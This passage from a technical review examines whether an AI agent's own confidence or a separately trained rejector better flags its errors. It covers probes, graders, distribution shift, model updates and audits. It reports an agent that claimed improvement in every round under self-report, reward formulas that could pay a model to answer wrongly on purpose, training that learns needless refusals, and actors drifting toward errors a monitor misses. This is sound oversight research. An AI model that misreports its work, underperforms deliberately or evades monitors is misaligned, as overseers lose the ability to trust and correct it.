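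The gain from using a second model with different weights seems to come from that model's knowledge rather than its separateness. In one comparison of five models, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, including its own, without any training on labels. Mistral-7B is just as separate from Qwen3-8B, but its judgements of Qwen's answers were no better than chance (0.506). Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the 27-billion-parameter model judged the smallest model's answers with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 68.7% when the smallest model judged its own. A developer who already uses the most capable available model as the actor can't get this benefit.

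The argument against self-judged deferral assumes that a model's wrong answer and its failure to notice the error have a common cause: a model that believes its wrong answer will tend to accept it on review. Some results also weakly support this assumption. Qwen2.5-72B was better at judging Llama3-70B's answers than its own (0.875 against 0.838), and the untrained Qwen3-8B did worse on its own answers than on those of any other model. But Mistral-7B showed the opposite pattern, and some models' errors may be easier to detect than others'.

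### Learning from several models' records

Xiao and colleagues also trained one Qwen3-8B predictor on the records of eight models and compared it with eight other copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on the records of a single model. The combined predictor ranked answers better for all eight models, with an average AUROC of 0.866 against 0.825. It also did better on a task closer to the coding agent's work, translating requests into database queries. There it reached 0.891 on Qwen2.5-7B's output, against 0.838 for the single-model predictor.

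When at most 5% of accepted answers could be wrong, the combined predictor allowed 30.0% more coverage for Llama3-70B than the model's own confidence did, and 10.8% more than the single-model predictor. This is useful evidence about confident errors, because a system can meet such a strict limit only if it ranks few wrong answers near the top, but it doesn't show how many of Llama's own confident errors the combined predictor caught.

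The combined predictor had eight times as many labels as each single-model one, but it doesn't seem to have learned much about individual models' weaknesses. In a version that was given only the question and the chosen option, removing the actor's name lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847, still well above the single-model predictor's 0.810. The combined predictor also did better on Phi-3-mini, a model absent from its training, than a predictor trained on Phi's own records (0.876 against 0.853).

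It had apparently learned mainly to check answers using Qwen's existing knowledge of the exam subjects. That would help less with the payment module in the earlier example, where the useful information was that this agent often fails on this code.

### Why equal performance doesn't prove independence

An actor may have private knowledge of its errors even if an outside model predicts them as well as the actor does. Ashuach and colleagues point out that the outside model may be detecting its own likely failures, which happen to be the actor's failures too.

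Suppose models A and B each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both are right on 600, both are wrong on 200, and only one is right on the remaining 200. B can predict perfectly which questions it will get right, but it has no information about A. If we use B's predictions about itself to predict A's results, they are correct on 800 questions, with an AUROC of 0.76. A probe on A's internal states might also reach 0.76 by using private information about A. The two predictors would look equally good, although B's predictions are wrong about A on every question where only one model is right.

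Ashuach and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes on each model's internal states as it read a question, to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. On the full test sets, probes on a model's own states had no general advantage over probes on another model's states. But two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

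On these questions, the model's own states gave better predictions for all three models on all three factual datasets. The improvement was about 5% of the distance between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. When the test also included a larger outside model, the raw differences were only 0.015 to 0.034. The differences grew in the later layers, which fits the idea that a model has some private information about whether it has retrieved a fact. The model's own states had no such advantage in mathematics, perhaps because a problem's structure makes it hard for every model.

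The factual gap is real but has little practical value so far. The reported differences imply that even the models' own probes reached AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.58 on these questions, averaged over layers. The test is also biased towards the model's own probe, because it includes only questions where the outside model's results are misleading. The advantage disappeared on the full range of questions that a developer faces.

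B correctly predicts the 200 shared failures only because it can detect that it would fail on those questions too. Used as a rejector, B would have no such signal for errors that both models make confidently, so average performance can be equal even when the confident errors overlap completely.

Newer models also find the same subjects difficult. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. A model's accuracy on each subject correlated at 0.83 with the other models' average accuracy, but only at 0.43 with its own forecasts, even when it could read the exact questions. Across several kinds of behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4 also predicted models from their past records better than the models predicted themselves from the same records (0.28 against 0.19). These were forecasts of average rates, so they don't show whether a model can recognise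 a particular mistake.

Researchers still disagree about whether models have private knowledge of their own behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Critics replied that models predict similar models well, and a model is most similar to itself. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own or the other's answers. Training on the other model's behaviour worked as well as training on their own.

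### Training the actor on its own errors

Hathidara's experiments come closest to changing only the labels. The actor, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, stated at each step its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. Training penalised the squared difference between that confidence and the attempt's outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), as in the reward formula given earlier.

In the first set of experiments, the agent learned from recorded attempts in three text-based environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), adventure games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The table gives the AUROC of its confidence across all steps. It also shows a baseline that uses only the step number and output length, and the trained confidence after statistically removing the effect of both.

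| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and length only | After training, with their effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The baseline did better than the trained confidence in two of the three environments, since failed attempts tend to run longer. But the agent had learned more than how long an attempt had lasted, because its confidence was still informative after correcting for length. Before training, its confidence was close to chance in all three environments after the same correction. The WebShop figures are imprecise because they are based on about 20 successful steps.

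In a further WebShop test, Hathidara checked whether the labels caused the improvement. Training with only the task reward gave an AUROC of 0.559. Six formulas for rewarding confidence based on how well it matched the outcome gave 0.820 to 0.882, with no clear difference among them, so the feedback on outcomes mattered much more than the choice of formula.

Hathidara then trained the agent while it acted in ALFWorld. Over the first three steps of each attempt, where the attempt's length can't reveal the outcome, the AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.737–0.790, depending on the reward. Training the agent only to state its confidence in the right format gave an AUROC of 0.708. Calibration error fell from 0.419 to at most 0.115, but much of that drop came from the agent learning that it usually fails.

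The improvement came mostly from recognising difficult tasks earlier. The AUROC at the first step, before any feedback from the environment, rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, none of the changes in the first three steps was statistically clear, though these comparisons covered only 7 to 13 tasks. In TextWorld, the agent did improve at telling such attempts apart, by 0.07 over the first three steps. It isn't clear whether the confidence reward or the practice in stating confidence produced that gain.

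So the trained actor and the separately trained rejector both learned more about tasks than about individual attempts. Hathidara suggests that learning about attempts requires training that contrasts good and bad attempts at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a separate predictor, trained partly on such pairs, that saved 15% to 20% of an agent's tokens by restarting unpromising attempts.

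### The actor against a separate classifier

Damani and colleagues rewarded both the answer and the confidence, using the formula z − (c − z)² given earlier, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They prove that this reward doesn't encourage a model to give worse answers so that it can be sure of failing. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states exactly p, the expected reward is

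p − p(1 − p) = p².

A better answer therefore always earns more. Some other formulas lack this property. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared one, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, so the model would earn more by answering wrongly on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would often lack the evidence to answer. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for right answers only, then trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to predict that model's errors from its reasoning and answers. They repeated the experiment on mathematics problems. The table gives AUROCs. For the separate classifier, each column shows the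 better of two versions.

| Source of confidence | HotpotQA | New tasks after HotpotQA | Mathematics | New tasks after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training: stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary training: probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary training: probe on the actor's states | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary training: separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
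| Confidence reward: stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Confidence reward after a warm-up | Not tested | Not tested | 0.78 | 0.66 |

The separate classifier had no consistent advantage over the actor trained on its own errors. The actor did slightly better on HotpotQA and clearly better on new tasks. The classifier did better on mathematics, but the two were equal there when the actor first learned from 500 examples of how to analyse uncertainty, written by another model. After this extra training, the actor was again better on new tasks.

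The answer's probability, which required no training on error labels, had the best AUROC on HotpotQA. Its calibration error was 0.36, compared with 0.03 for the actor trained with the confidence reward, but a developer could correct that by rescaling the probability.

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why the actor's confidence carried over better to new tasks. The actor reasons about its uncertainty before stating a number, its confidence has to keep adjusting as its accuracy improves during training, and it can use the internal representations that produced the answer. The reasoning seems to help, since calibration error on new tasks rose from 0.21 to 0.26 when the model trained on HotpotQA had to state its confidence without it. The case for shared representations is weaker, because the probe had access to the actor's final-layer states and still did worse than the classifier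 everywhere, though it was a much simpler predictor.

The comparison is imperfect because the classifier and the model with the confidence reward were predicting different sets of errors. The classifier judged the model with ordinary training, while the model with the confidence reward judged itself. The two models' accuracies were close, however, at 63.0% and 62.1% on HotpotQA.

### Changing what the evaluator can see

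Park and Choi had an agent repeatedly edit a website's sign-up pages to increase sign-ups. A simulator with a fixed group of artificial users determined how many signed up after each change. The agent had no access to the simulator. An evaluator accepted or rejected each change, and rejected changes were undone.

The study compared three evaluators. With self-report, the system accepted any change the agent made and explained. With the judge, a stronger model read the complete files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. The external evaluator read the simulator's results and accepted only changes that increased sign-ups.

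| Evaluator | Accepted changes that didn't help | Improvements rejected | Final sign-ups (33 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 56% | 0% | 77 |
| Stronger judge | 44% | 38% | 87 |
| External results | 0% | 0% | 113 |

The external evaluator's zeros follow from its rule, so the test was needed only to show how well a capable judge could do without the results. The judge made many mistakes in both directions. For example, it approved adding customer endorsements above the sign-up button as harmless, but sign-ups fell by 10.

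In a second task, success meant meeting a written list of requirements, such as an email field and exactly three sign-up steps. The judge could check every requirement in the files, and it accepted no useless changes. Under self-report, half of the accepted changes were still useless. The judge's errors in the original task therefore came from missing information rather than a general inability to assess the agent's work.

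The self-report condition is weaker evidence about self-judged deferral. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds of the original task, but nobody asked it for a probability or gave it a reason to decline. A gate that accepts every such claim is a much weaker baseline than an agent with a confidence threshold.

The experiment also doesn't fully separate the effect of extra information from that of error labels. The simulator calculated sign-ups from four features of the pages: a clear sign-up button, page size, the number of steps and the length of the text. The judge could see all four, but it didn't know how much each mattered. A rejector trained on past changes and their results could have learned how much each mattered, and might then have predicted the effect of a new change without seeing its result. The judge had a record of its own verdicts but not of the outcomes, so it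 may have lacked error labels more than information about the change it was judging.

The external evaluator measures what a change did instead of predicting it, much as a developer might run the tax patch on a copy of last month's orders and compare the charges. When such a test is possible before release, it is better than either kind of confidence. But the test is only as good as its measure. When the agent removed an email-verification step, the simulator counted the extra sign-ups as progress, while the judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified users.

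Park and Choi describe the study as a pilot, with three repetitions of six rounds per evaluator, and acknowledge that the size of the gap depends on the weights they gave the four features. The external evaluator's advantage didn't require detailed feedback, since final sign-ups averaged 110 when the agent learned only whether each change was accepted.

### Can the decision stay with the actor?

These results allow a reasonable defence of letting the actor judge when to defer. A separate model helps mainly when it knows more than the actor. The actor can itself learn from error labels, and Damani and colleagues found that an actor trained this way generalised to new tasks better than a separate classifier. A developer can also give the actor any evidence a rejector would have received. Gollakota and colleagues' theorem supports the same view, because a rejector with the same inputs can outperform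 the actor's confidence only by using information that the confidence doesn't reflect. On this view, a successful rejector is evidence that the actor needs better training.

For the coding agent, this would mean rewarding it when its stated confidence matches how its patches later turn out, instead of building a second model to monitor it. The agent might then learn to state 0.58 on the payment module and ask for a review. It's unclear whether it would still miss its most confident errors, because neither Hathidara nor Damani and colleagues counted those separately. The evidence for separate rejectors has the same gap.

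The strongest reply is that the actor's confidence can change whenever its training continues. In Hathidara's results, the entropy of the agent's token probabilities predicted success quite well before training, with AUROCs of 0.667 in TextWorld and 0.806 in WebShop. Training improved the agent's stated confidence but also made its token probabilities much more concentrated, and the AUROCs for entropy fell to 0.399 and 0.430. A developer who had set a deferral threshold on entropy would then have trusted the failures more than the successes.

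Ordinary training can harm stated confidence too. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, training on HotpotQA with a reward only for right answers raised the calibration error on new tasks from 0.40 to 0.46. An actor that has learned to state its confidence accurately could presumably lose that ability if later training omits the confidence reward, though they didn't test this. Training a model to describe its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. After Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned a model on a record of its behaviour, it behaved differently, so its predictions partly described the earlier version.

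Training for better confidence may also make the actor worse at its task. The warm-up that gave the best confidence on mathematics reduced accuracy on other tasks to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training. Training a separate rejector can't reduce the actor's accuracy in this way, because it doesn't change the actor's weights.

*AgentForesight* (2026) makes the related argument that developers can retrain or replace a separate auditor without retraining the agents it watches. In its experiments, a trained auditor scored 2.84 times as high at identifying failures as an agent reflecting on its own work, although both used the same base model. But the auditor differed from the agent in its weights and its training on failures, so this result can't show that separation caused the gain.

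A rejector with fixed weights can become less accurate when the actor is updated, because the new actor may make errors that the old labels don't cover. Training on several models' records may reduce this problem. Xiao and colleagues' combined predictor had no training data from Qwen3-32B, but it judged that model's answers about as well as a predictor trained on the model's own records (0.877 against 0.876). However, the test used exam questions, and the predictor could often identify the right answer regardless of which model gave it.

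## When does a separately trained rejector stop working?

A rejector learns from records of an actor's past cases. It can fail if new cases differ from those records, if the records contain too few of the actor's errors, if some labels are wrong, or if the actor has changed since the records were made. Even accurate warnings can do harm if the system responds to them badly.

### New kinds of task

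In the payment-module example, a rejector that received file names caught 84 of the agent's 100 errors. Suppose the shop then adds subscriptions in a new module. Only 60% of the agent's subscription patches work, but its confidence stays at 0.9. The rejector accepts them all, because 98% of patches outside the payment module used to work. If subscriptions make up 100 of the next 1,000 tasks, the agent makes about 130 errors instead of 100, and the rejector misses 42% of them instead of 16%. Both figures rise because the subscription module is unlike anything in the agent's or the rejector's training data.

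*U-Space* (2026) measured this effect on five kinds of error detector that use a language model's internal signals. Each was trained on 256 labelled answers to one benchmark and tested on others. One linear probe's average AUROC fell from 0.754 on the training benchmark to 0.616 on the others. When answers were matched for length, the drop was smaller, from 0.720 to 0.635, so part of the original drop came from a link between length and correctness that did not carry over to the other benchmarks.

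A probe can do worse than chance on data unlike its training set. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on other datasets, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on each of those datasets worked much better, so the models' activations contained signs of error, but in a different direction from the one the TruthfulQA probes had learned. Training one probe on several datasets together raised the AUROC on unseen datasets by 0.23 to 0.42 in three of the models.

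The drop is usually much smaller within a field. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) combined several confidence scores into one and tested the combined score on a second dataset in the same field, for example moving from one set of mathematics problems to another. In 28 such tests, the AUROC never fell by more than 0.03. But the drop can be larger even when the task is the same. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on a dataset that included summaries, and they lost 0.10 to 0.17 AUROC on summaries from another dataset.

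A rejector's inputs also affect how well it works on new datasets. Srey, Wu and colleagues compared 19 kinds of input in *From Signals to Transfer* (2026). Raw activations and attention patterns did best on familiar datasets but lost much of their advantage on new ones, where a few summary measures held up better. More complex probes generally transferred worse. The rejector that scores best on familiar cases may therefore do badly on new ones.

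Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, trained a predictor that compares an agent's run with a few labelled runs of the same task. It worked on new tasks from benchmarks used in training, but on unseen benchmarks it did no better than an untrained version of the same network, however many benchmarks the training had covered. A predictor for coding agents transferred better in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026). After training on one collection of coding runs, it reached an AUROC of 0.715 on another, compared with 0.780 for a predictor trained on that other collection.

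Adding varied cases to the training data helps, as it did for Kamath and colleagues' rejector, but the data can't include cases from a module that doesn't exist yet. The safe response is to defer every subscription patch until the developer has labelled enough of them.

### Too few errors to learn from

A more reliable actor leaves fewer errors to learn from. If an actor is wrong on 1% of cases, auditing 10,000 cases yields 100 errors. Suppose 30 are confident errors and the rejector misses 12 of them. The estimated miss rate is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 23% to 59%, so the rejector might catch three quarters of the actor's confident errors or fewer than half.

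Narrowing that interval to about five percentage points either way would require about 370 confident errors, and finding that many would mean auditing more than 120,000 cases. For an actor that is wrong on 0.1% of cases, it would mean auditing more than a million.

Even if the rejector had caught all 30 confident errors, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 10%. So when a company says that its actor is right 99.9% of the time and that a rejector catches most of the remaining errors, the second claim needs far more evidence than the first, because a test on 10,000 cases would contain only about ten errors, perhaps three of them confident.

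The same shortage affects training. Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough to train a useful probe, and *Automata from Agent Traces* suggests that 16 to 160 labelled runs may be enough for agents. But the models in these studies fail often. If a quarter of 256 answers are wrong, the training set contains 64 errors. An actor that is wrong 1% of the time would take about 6,400 cases to make that many.

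Developers can collect errors with less effort, but each method has a drawback. Auditing the cases where the actor is least confident finds more errors per review, but the actor would have flagged these anyway. Developers can use errors from weaker models, although Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' results suggest that weaker agents' failures are easier to recognise. They can also plant errors, but the models in Tsui's experiments corrected many planted errors and few of their own.

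### Labels with the same blind spot

Most developers can't check thousands of outputs by hand, so they usually get their error labels from another language model or from software tests. If a grader passes 30 out of 100 confident errors, the records will show 70 errors and 30 successes. A rejector that learns these labels perfectly will flag the 70 and accept the 30. If the same grader also labels the test cases, the rejector will appear to catch every error, even though it misses 30% of them.

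Graders can accept wrong answers even when they are given the correct one. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) checked 100 verdicts by hand for each of several older models in this setting. On mathematics problems, Gemma-2-27b had a false-positive rate of 15% and GPT-4o had no false positives, though GPT-4o wrongly rejected 10%. All of these mistakes involved units of measurement, so a rejector trained on Gemma's labels could learn that a wrong unit doesn't matter. Judges that don't have the correct answer also tend to err by accepting wrong solutions. This accounted for 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026).

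Using several judges may not help. Rao and Callison-Burch also took the median verdict of their three language models on the decision models' most confident errors. The median matched Jev's wrong answer in 82 of 84 cases and the Decider's in 73 of 84. A developer who used this panel to label either model's past verdicts would mark most of these errors as correct.

#### Incomplete tests

A coding agent's patch usually counts as right if it passes the project's tests. *UTBoost* (2025) found inadequate tests for 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write faulty patches that passed the existing tests, then added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

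One issue required a database password to be passed on as text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed. A rejector trained on these results would be trained on 25 examples of the same mistake labelled as a success. A test that catches this mistake arguably demands more than the issue asked for, so the true share of faulty patches may be below 20%. Still, Barkan and colleagues and Shi and Assunção took their outcomes from this benchmark, so some of the outcomes counted as successes in their studies are probably failures.

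#### Which label errors spread

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) distinguishes wrong labels that do lasting damage from those that don't. Yue and Vance trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 point for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for abstaining. These models are actors rather than rejectors, but they learned from the grader when to abstain.

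One grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After the model was trained, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new questions, as expected by chance. The model had memorised individual mistakes without learning a general rule.

Grading errors about a whole kind of question did spread to other questions of that kind. Among the 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly answered twelve about the capitals of countries that no longer exist. Yue and Vance changed only the grader's verdicts on those twelve. When the grader accepted all twelve answers, the trained model refused 5% of the other such questions it could answer correctly. When the grader rejected them all, the model refused 90%. It abstained on only 6% to 8% of all questions in either case, so the overall abstention rate did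 not reveal these refusals. A majority vote of five judges caused the same problem, because the judges rejected the same correct answers.

The grader marked these correct answers wrong, which led to needless abstention. A rejector trained with a grader that accepts a whole kind of error might learn to accept it too, but this experiment is only indirect evidence for that.

#### Biased tests

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025), Santilli, Goliński and colleagues worked out how faulty labels affect a test. Grading mistakes that are unrelated to the score being tested add noise and may pull the AUROC towards 0.5, but they don't favour any method. Mistakes that are related to the score make the AUROC systematically wrong. For example, graders that count shared words tend to mark long answers as wrong. Answer length therefore looked like a competitive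 sign of error with these graders, but it ranked last when a language model did the grading.

A rejector trained on a grader's verdicts is bound to share some of the grader's mistakes, so the developer needs to test it on labels from another source, ideally people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how a small human-checked sample can correct a larger set of verdicts. Its example is a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If an actor is right 90% of the time, this judge will accept 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of its answers. Solving the same equation for the actor's accuracy recovers the 90%.

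That correction fixes the average but leaves errors in the individual labels that a rejector trains on. It also assumes that the judge is equally reliable everywhere. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that judges' performance can be uneven across a test set. Judges may do worst on the actor's confident errors, so the human-checked sample has to include enough cases where the actor was confident and the grader agreed with it.

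### A changed actor

When a developer updates the coding agent, some of the rejector's records go out of date. The new version may handle the payment module well but misread discount codes. The old rejector would keep deferring good payment patches and accepting faulty discount patches. The update may also change what the agent's activations mean, which is a further problem for a rejector that reads them.

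The best measurements come from Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*. For each of three open models, they trained a confidence estimator on versions saved early in initial training and tested it on versions saved later in that training. They also looked separately at questions that only one of two later versions answered correctly. The table shows AUROCs for Olmo 3 32B on TriviaQA.

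| Source of confidence | All questions | Questions whose result changed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for an early version, reused unchanged | 0.832 | 0.500 |
| Estimator trained on early versions | 0.860 | 0.688 |
| Agreement among the current version's own answers | 0.903 | 0.808 |
| Estimator trained on the versions tested | 0.898 | 0.827 |
| Higher confidence for later versions, whatever the question | 0.548 | 0.712 |

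The estimates in the first row ignore the update, yet they reach 0.832 over all questions because the versions mostly get the same questions right. A rejector could therefore score well on an ordinary test after an update even if it had missed everything that changed. On the changed questions, the estimator trained on early versions did worse than the simple rule that later versions are more often right.

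Training an estimator on several early versions of a model instead of one raised the AUROC on changed questions from 0.642 to 0.806 for one model, but made little difference for the other two. Estimators also transferred much better to later versions than to earlier ones. For the smaller Olmo model, an estimator trained on a version 10% of the way through training reached 0.870 on the finished model, but one trained on the finished model reached only 0.671 on the early version. A company that rolls back a faulty update may therefore need to restore the old rejector as well.

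A rejector that doesn't read the actor's activations avoids some of these problems, but it can fall short when the actor becomes more capable than the rejector. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues tested the combined predictor of Xiao and colleagues, which is built on Qwen3-8B. When the actor was the smaller Olmo model, the predictor did as well on changed questions as an estimator trained on the tested versions. It did worse than the estimator with the other two models, on questions that Qwen3-8B more often couldn't answer itself.

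A rejector also loses some accuracy when it is used on a model it wasn't trained on. Gill and colleagues' predictor averaged 0.795 on a model's runs when trained on one other model, 0.835 when trained on two others, and about 0.86 when its training included the model itself. In *ActProbe* (2026), a failure detector trained on one robot controller reached only 0.58 to 0.70 on another. Alpman (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between language models using only unlabelled text. Averaging probes from several models helped, but closed less than half of the remaining gap.

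Training can also favour errors that the rejector doesn't detect if developers reward the actor for outputs that the rejector accepts.

### A correct prediction and a harmful response

A rejector's warning helps only if the response to it works better than leaving the actor alone. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues tested this in *The Intervention Paradox* (2026). They trained a small model, the critic, to predict from an agent's latest steps whether a run would fail. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times per run.

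The critic monitored three agents in three environments: HotPotQA, GAIA (general assistant tasks) and ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). The table shows the percentage-point change in success rate under the best of four versions of the intervention.

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | −2.3 | −4.4 | +2.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.0 | −3.3 | +1.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | −25.5 | −30.0 | +0.5 |

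To see why, write f for the share of runs that fail without intervention, r for the share of those that the intervention rescues (recoveries), and d for the share of successful runs that it ruins (disruptions). The success rate changes by f × r − (1 − f) × d, so intervening helps only if

f > d / (r + d).

In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen failed on 42 without the critic. The interventions turned 7 of these failures into successes and 11 of the 58 successes into failures. The rescue rate r is therefore about 0.17 and the damage rate d about 0.19. At those rates, intervening would help only if more than 53% of runs failed.

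Vasudev and colleagues also give totals for HotPotQA and GAIA together: 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM, 66 and 31 for Qwen, and 61 and 62 for MiniMax. These totals are hard to interpret because they imply that the interventions helped GLM and Qwen, but the success rates show otherwise.

All the analysed disruptions began in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer. When asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen had the answer at once, but the critic predicted failure, so Qwen started searching. The search set off further warnings, and Qwen ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax gave no answer in 46% of HotPotQA runs with the critic, compared with 3% without it.

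A better critic would not have changed much. If the system had intervened only in HotPotQA runs that would otherwise fail, the success rate would have risen by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points.

#### A trial before deployment

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 tasks with and without the intervention to estimate f, r and d. In their ALFWorld trial, Qwen failed on 89% of tasks, r was 12% and d was 56%, which puts the threshold at 82%. The failure rate was above the threshold, so the rule predicted a benefit, and the full test on 202 tasks found one. The method is sound, but at that failure rate 50 tasks contain only about five successes, so the estimate of d is very rough.

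#### Why handing over is different

In these experiments, the agent that was about to fail also had to act on the warning, whereas under deferral someone else takes over. A reviewer who errs on a share q of cases rescues r = 1 − q of the failures and ruins d = q of the successes, so the threshold d / (r + d) equals q. If the reviewer errs one time in ten, deferring improves results whenever the chance of failure is above 10%, ignoring the reviewer's time. A false alarm about a good tax patch takes up the reviewer's time, but the reviewer will usually keep the patch.

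This advantage depends on a competent reviewer deciding the case. If a developer instead sends the patch back to the agent with a note that it is probably wrong, deferral becomes the kind of intervention that hurt MiniMax.

Shi and Assunção point out that a retry helps when one attempt went badly, but not when the issue is beyond the agent. In their data, 448 of 994 failures were on issues that none of the seven models solved, so switching between those models couldn't have helped either. On such issues, the sensible choice is to stop or call a human.

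### Auditing accepted cases

A developer who reviews only deferred patches never learns which accepted ones were wrong. The remedy is to check a random sample of accepted cases thoroughly, using a different method from the one that supplied the training labels. Because the sample is random, the check can reveal every kind of miss described above, as well as kinds nobody thought to look for.

Auditing accepted cases is expensive. In the example of 10,000 cases with 100 errors, suppose the system accepts 9,000 cases, including the 12 confident errors that the rejector misses. An audit of 1,000 accepted cases finds one or two of these errors on average and has about a one-in-four chance of finding none. If a review costs 1 unit and a faulty patch costs 20, the audit costs 1,000 units, while all 12 errors cost 240. The audit is worthwhile only if its findings improve decisions on many later cases,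 or if a single missed error could cost far more than 20 units. Even if an audit of 3,000 cases found no errors, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.1%.

Developers can reduce the auditing needed by checking some groups more heavily, for instance 20% of accepted patches in new modules or after an update and 2% of the rest. To estimate the total number of errors, they count each error found in the first group 5 times and each error found in the second 50 times.

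A language model can also screen the accepted cases first. The judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones would flag about 900 of the 9,000 cases, including 8 of the 12 errors. Checking the flagged cases would find far more errors per case than random checking, but the judge would pass the other 4 errors, so people still need to check a random sample of the cases it passes.

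The developer should also save the rejector's score for cases that the actor deferred on its own. A human has already reviewed these cases, so this half of the test for decorrelation takes almost no extra work.
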